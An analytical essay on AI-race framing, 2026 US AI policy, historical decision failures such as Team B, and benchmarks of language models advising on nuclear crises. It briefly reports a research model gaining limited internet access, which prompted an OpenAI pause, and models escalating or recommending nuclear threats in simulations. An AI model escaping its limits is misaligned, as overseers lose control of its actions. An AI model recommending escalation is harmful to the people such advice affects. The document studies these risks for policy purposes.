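Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The Moon race ended when someone landed, but countries will go on improving AI indefinitely. To win for good, they argue, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They think leaders should admit it if that is the goal.

They also argue that leads do not last, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had done this with its systems through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

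Leaks matter for Aschenbrenner's safety argument. Suppose an American company would reach a dangerous capability in January 2030 at its normal pace, and a Chinese company can copy it four months after seeing it. If the American company sprints and gets there in January 2029, the Chinese company follows in May 2029. The lead is four months in both cases, so the sprint gains no extra time for safety, and everyone has a year less to prepare. But if the Chinese company works independently and would get there in January 2031 either way, the sprint stretches the American lead from one year to two. The American company could then spend a year on safety and still be a year ahead.

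Which case is closer to the truth depends on what holds the rival back. Ideas about how to train a model spread within months. The skill and machinery for making the best chips spread much more slowly, as Arbel and Tokson accept, and the United States could still have a durable lead in chipmaking. They reply to the prediction of runaway self-improvement that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will set limits. This is plausible, but nobody has seen what happens when AI does nearly all AI research.

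Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether removing regulation would serve it. It would do so only if the lead lasts, regulation substantially slows companies down, and the extra speed is worth the extra danger. Abiri doubts all three. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and once a dangerous capability spreads, a country without safeguards is exposed to it too. The doubt that regulation substantially slows companies has the weakest support, since much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.

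Arbel and Tokson also argue that the AI race has no finish line, yet they accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. If it did, there might be a finish line. They answer that deploying superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. That may well be a good reason not to cross the line, but it doesn't show that the line doesn't exist.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, avoid this difficulty because they take the possibility of decisive superiority seriously. They see three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third means that even the country that builds superintelligence first can lose. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack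 rather than let the United States gain total superiority, and an American monopoly could help an American dictator. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead to make AI safer, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

They acknowledge that their own proposals also have a weakness. Better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then no agreement about large data centres could prevent it. An agreement might still give people time to learn how to control such systems.

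Arbel and Tokson argue that framing AI as a race hides the options of cooperating on safety standards, developing AI at a measured pace, regulating it, and making international agreements on military AI. They write that none of these is conceivable if the only question is who finishes first. This claim is too strong, because people proposed all four in 2026, while Trump was still talking about winning.

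### Checking models before release

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The draft would have set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government new models before releasing them. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the draft to fears that powerful systems such as Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet released, could threaten national security and the economy through cyberattacks. Banks were worried too, according to Scripps News' *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge*.

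Trump called off an order to rein in AI because, he said, the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). His explanation suggests that the race frame blocked the order, but Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) found the reason less clear, because some of its sources said that several chief executives could not come to the signing ceremony.

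By 2 June Trump had issued an order after all. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) reports that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The race with China can't have changed much in twelve days, so either the objection based on it was weak or some change to the text had met it. The option came back because officials feared a specific kind of harm that a particular model might soon do, and it came back in a form that delayed the companies little.

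The arrangement did not stay entirely voluntary. Washington had used export controls for years to slow China down. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make an American company, Anthropic, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### Slowing down

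On 12 September Amodei said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Amodei and Altman had both helped spread the framing of AI as a race. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown.

Trump used the race to reject the idea the next day, although the people building the technology had brought it back into public debate by asking for a slowdown. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. On that view, slowing down for safety makes no sense, because safety comes from winning. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted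 to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but Congress was divided.

This episode counts against the view that the race frame is only a lobbying tool. Several of the companies that had used it now wanted something else, but the president still held to it without their support. Not every company had changed its position, however. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg calling only a month earlier for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

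On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's appeal, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The accident made pausing an option again without anyone first having to win an argument about China. The pause was too short to show whether competitors would also have slowed down. But OpenAI also says that the stricter requirements it has since adopted are slowing its releases, which is a more lasting change.

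Trump's own statements on AI risk wavered. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the bad side of AI needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). In November, then, he accepted some safeguards, but only on a condition about China, much as Kennedy in his memorandum considered only programmes in which the United States could win.

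### Talking to China

In spring 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. At about the same time, the U.S. and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. After a September summit, Washington announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xiao recommends small steps, including such a channel.

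The opening for cooperation was narrow. By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. In November he met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) points out that no written statement included this.

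Cooperation therefore came back as a subject for discussion, mainly because the two presidents were meeting anyway and needed things to agree on. Before officials could compare it with racing as an option, somebody would have to write down what each side would stop doing and how the other could check. Truman's advisers never did this for the Fermi-Rabi pledge.

### The bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), also from Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the weakest on standards and sets no binding federal safety rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one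 Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

That last power would let an official order a measured pace, which Trump had dismissed in September. The option came back partly because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong legislation much more likely as a result, although AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local contests.

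None of the three is law, and Trump would have to sign any bill that passes. Even if he signed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, whether a company slows down for safety would depend largely on the company and on how the president thinks slowing down would affect the American lead.

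## What helps decision-makers ask better questions?

In 1949 nobody gave Truman a developed proposal for a test ban, and the leaders of the Manhattan Project never formally reviewed its purpose when the news from Germany changed. Researchers and officials have proposed procedures that might prevent such failures. The reasoning behind these procedures is usually easy to follow, but there is little evidence that they work, especially for governments facing a rival.

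### Before anyone proposes an option

The simplest procedure is to write down the objective before discussing any option, so that people don't seize on the first idea and then look for ways to make it work. In Nutt's study, managers who began with an objective did better than those who began with a ready-made idea. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Stop Jumping to Solutions!* describes the same habit among senior executives, who tend to pick a couple of options quickly and spend most of their time comparing them. It recommends using a grid of options and criteria to find more of both, as well as to score the obvious options.

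A grid that compares options against criteria does not help if the objective already assumes a race. If the first criterion is "before the rival", any option that involves stopping will fail it. It helps to ask why being first matters and to write down the answer as the objective. Sometimes being first is the aim, as it was for Kennedy in 1961, and then the leader can at least say so openly.

Decision-makers can also require at least one option that depends on the rival's agreement. In 1949 this rule would have made Truman's advisers consider a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb. The case for the rule rests on examples like this one, not on experiments. Staff who dislike the idea could comply with a single vague sentence, so the rule should require them to say what each side would stop doing, how the other side could check, and what would happen if one side cheated.

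People also think of fewer options when they believe they are short of time. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task, but the researchers warned one group it would have to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and gave less thought to the consequences. A leader can avoid some of this harm by telling staff when the decision is really due.

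### Organising disagreement

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system called multiple advocacy. Advisers with different views argue their cases before the president, who acts as a magistrate and makes the final decision. A neutral senior assistant, the custodian, makes sure that each view has a capable advocate and steps in if one side has much less information, influence or skill at persuasion. In 1949 a custodian could have asked Fermi and Rabi to explain to Acheson the pledge they had proposed, or found someone else to explain it.

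Multiple advocacy needs enough time for a real debate and a president who takes part in it. It can also become a formality if a leader lets dissenters speak and then ignores them. The evidence for it, like the evidence for the rule about the rival's agreement, comes mainly from past decisions.

Devil's advocacy takes fewer people, since only one person has to argue against the plan. After the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy suggested that his brother should always have someone in this role. President Carter could have benefited from one in 1980, when he gave final approval for an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The mission's only sceptic, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, had just left town, and the mission failed. But Renshon and Renshon point out that everyone knows an appointed critic is playing a part. A real dissenter would look for allies and try to stop the plan.

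In dialectical inquiry, a second group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two groups then debate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory research found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. This is a little discouraging, because dialectical inquiry is more likely to challenge the question, whereas a devil's advocate can attack the proposed answer without challenging the question at all.

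Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, set steps for exposing assumptions. In one, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In Operation RYaN, this would have shown that lights on late in a ministry fitted both ordinary overtime and preparations for war. The method cannot identify the right explanation if nobody has listed it. Researchers have tested structured analytic techniques only a few times, with mixed results.

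### A written condition for looking again

Leaders who start a programme because of a belief about a rival can write down in advance what would make them reconsider. In 1942, for example, Roosevelt's officials could have agreed to review the atomic bomb project if British and American intelligence put the chance of a German bomb below 5 per cent. Leaders should also name the person who has to call the review.

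Renshon and Renshon similarly recommend that leaders re-examine their framing of an issue at a set interval, but they doubt that many will, because first framings tend to persist. They also note that people are more likely to put more resources into a failing venture when they have to justify themselves to others. A stopping condition written at the start might help, because an official could then stop the programme as planned without having to admit a mistake. This expectation is reasonable but still needs testing.

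### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders challenge its main annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the estimates had understated Soviet progress. CIA director William Colby had resisted the idea of an outside challenge, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Three outside panels, known as Team B, studied the same secret data as the official analysts. Two panels dealt with technical questions, one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other on Soviet air defences. The third dealt with Soviet strategic objectives, and the name "Team B" usually refers to this panel.

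Its leader was Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. The other nine members were:

- Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68
- Daniel Graham, a retired general and former head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency
- John Vogt and Jasper Welch, both Air Force generals
- Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss, both ambassadors
- William Van Cleave, a professor who had taken part in arms talks with the Soviet Union
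- Thomas Wolfe of RAND
- Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states that the panel's task was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates allowed and, if so, to explain what had gone wrong with the estimates. Its introduction says the members were "deliberately selected" from experts who took a more sombre view than the intelligence agencies. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking whether he should judge between the two views or argue for one. CIA officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could.

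People can make a good case for many false claims, and nobody asked another panel to argue that Soviet aims were less ambitious. The original panel also had only twelve weeks.

The panel's members accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought the weapons were useful only for deterrence. The panel argued from Soviet military writings and weapons programmes that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

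On 5 November the two sides met at CIA headquarters. The agency let young analysts open the debate against generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalls that one question left the analysts' spokesman silent, with his mouth open. The New York Times reported the panel's conclusions on its front page in late December.

### What the Soviet Union was really doing

Later evidence contradicts most of what the panels argued. The main sources are the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective by former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff; interviews with Soviet officials in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*; and Soviet documents that Podvig (2008) used in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*.

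| What Team B argued | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| They might convert their SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| The needs of the civilian economy did not limit their nuclear forces | Soviet leaders had just slowed military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |
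| Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war | A Soviet Defence Ministry study had found in 1968 that they could not, even if they struck first |
| Soviet missiles were more accurate than the official estimate | They were less accurate |

The last claim came from one of the technical panels. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius within which half its warheads land. The official estimate for the new Soviet missiles had been 470 metres, and it generally fell to about 400 after Team B's challenge. According to the Soviet documents, the true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the estimate had moved in the wrong direction.

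The panel on objectives also reasoned badly about submarines. The Soviets had done a great deal of research on detecting American submarines by means other than sound, but no finished system had appeared. The panel found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might have already deployed one. But if seeing such a system would have been evidence that it existed, not seeing one was at least weak evidence that it didn't. The panel had a better argument when it objected that the official estimate was too sure the Soviets would not succeed in the next ten years.

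### Was Team B's question a fair one?

Pipes and his colleagues had good reason to be dissatisfied. In 1964 the official estimate was that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but they had 1,371. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with fewer missiles than the Americans had. Pipes was right that no one should assume a rival thinks as they do. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments of adversaries.

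In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) accepted that outside review was legitimate but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the panel on objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap.

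Moynihan's comparison is fair, but sceptics told to make the strongest case would also have needed opponents. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking who was right. The complaint was reasonable in 1978. Evidence that has appeared since mostly contradicts Team B, but it does not vindicate the official analysts. In 1981 they thought Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of America's Minuteman silos, a capability that Podvig calculates the Soviets barely reached in 1991.

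The committee liked the two technical panels much better, because their members and the official analysts had listened to each other. But one of them, the panel on accuracy, made the estimate worse. A fair debate makes people more likely to find their mistakes, but it cannot supply evidence that neither side has.

Accounts differ on how much Team B changed the official estimate. Pipes thought the estimate had shifted to his panel's position, while the committee rejected a press report that it had turned "around 180 degrees". Garthoff found only a small effect and wrote that the CIA had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

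One of the committee's recommendations was that "policymakers must define the questions, not the answers". Team B shows how hard it is to define a question without influencing the answer. The board asked the panel to argue one side and helped choose members who already held that view, though it did not tell them what to conclude.

### Would AI advisers widen the list?

Officials can now ask a language model for options, and it may well suggest some that their staff have missed, but they still have to write the question. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an American military command that feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Russia. A model that only answers that question will not suggest first checking whether the troops are on a routine exercise.

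Early tests gave models a fixed list of actions. In a 2024 study that the same paper describes, models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war, during a simulated 14-day crisis. They tended to escalate and build up their arms.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how much the question affects the answer. They gave 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the country the model was advising and, in the crisis scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every version five times. The table shows how often the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in a crisis.

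| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible | Up 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no clear change for the other five |
| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | 31% instead of 10%, on average |
| Asking exactly the same question five times | On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others |

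Almost all of these recommendations were to threaten to use the weapons, and very few were to use them. The alarming sentences affected the recommendations less than the country did, and some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear policies. The third result is a warning to officials who ask a model once and treat that one reply as representative.

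The options offered also affect what models recommend. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), adding a middle option generally made models less likely to recommend staying out of a conflict. Jensen and colleagues' arms-control scenarios originally had only two options, to cooperate or not, and Gemini and GLM refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated a few scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

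An official who saw only the first set of answers might conclude that the models opposed arms control. But when the question allowed alternatives to the listed options, the models suggested the kind of option that Truman's advisers had failed to develop. The sample was small, with 24 answers from eight models responding to only three prompts. In the other scenarios, the models' alternatives were mostly close to options already on the list.

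Other simulations give less reason to expect a model to find a way out of a crisis. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient and shrewd without a time limit, but under a deadline it was vulnerable to opponents that took nuclear gambles. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models in Payne's study sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. Kennedy's offer to remove the missiles from Turkey was such a concession. Language also mattered in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

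These models are all older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may behave differently. For now, an official would do well to describe the situation and ask the model for options before showing it any list, then repeat the request several times with different wording. If the answers vary, the official will at least have more options to consider.

### Working through a briefing

Suppose North's navy is developing a network of underwater drones that can track missile submarines, and South is working on one too. North's defence minister receives a briefing titled "How do we field this system before the rival?"

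The minister first asks why being first matters. The admirals reply that South's network could find North's missile submarines and leave North unable to retaliate after an attack. The minister can therefore restate the objective as keeping enough submarines hidden that South could never expect to destroy them all. If the admirals had said they wanted to destroy South's submarines, that would have been a different objective, and the minister would have had to decide whether North wanted it.

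The staff then draw up four options, one of which needs South's agreement.

| Option | Effect on North's submarines | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Field North's network first | None directly, because finding South's submarines does not hide North's | South may fear for its own submarines and speed up |
| Refit the submarines now to make them harder to find | Protects them whatever South does | Very expensive, and perhaps unnecessary |
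| Offer South a ban on testing such networks at sea, and design the refit in the meantime | Protects them for as long as both sides comply | South may refuse or cheat |
| Continue laboratory research and refit only if South begins sea tests | Protects them if the warning comes early enough | Does nothing to discourage South from testing |

The original question would have led to only the first option, which does the least for the objective. Supporters of that option can argue that North would learn how to hide from a network by building one, but North would learn some of this from laboratory research without threatening South.

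The choice among the other three depends on how long South would need to get from its first sea test to a working network. If the refit takes three years and North would detect a sea test within a year, North can safely wait as long as South would need more than four years. The analysts' best estimate is six, so the minister chooses to offer the ban. If South refuses, or accepts and then cheats, North will still have about two years to spare, so the decision is sound even if the minister has misjudged South's intentions.

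If South needed only three years, North would have to start the refit at once, though it could still offer the ban. The minister therefore requires in writing that the chief scientist, who does not work on the network, reopen the decision within a month if North detects a sea test or the six-year estimate falls below four years.
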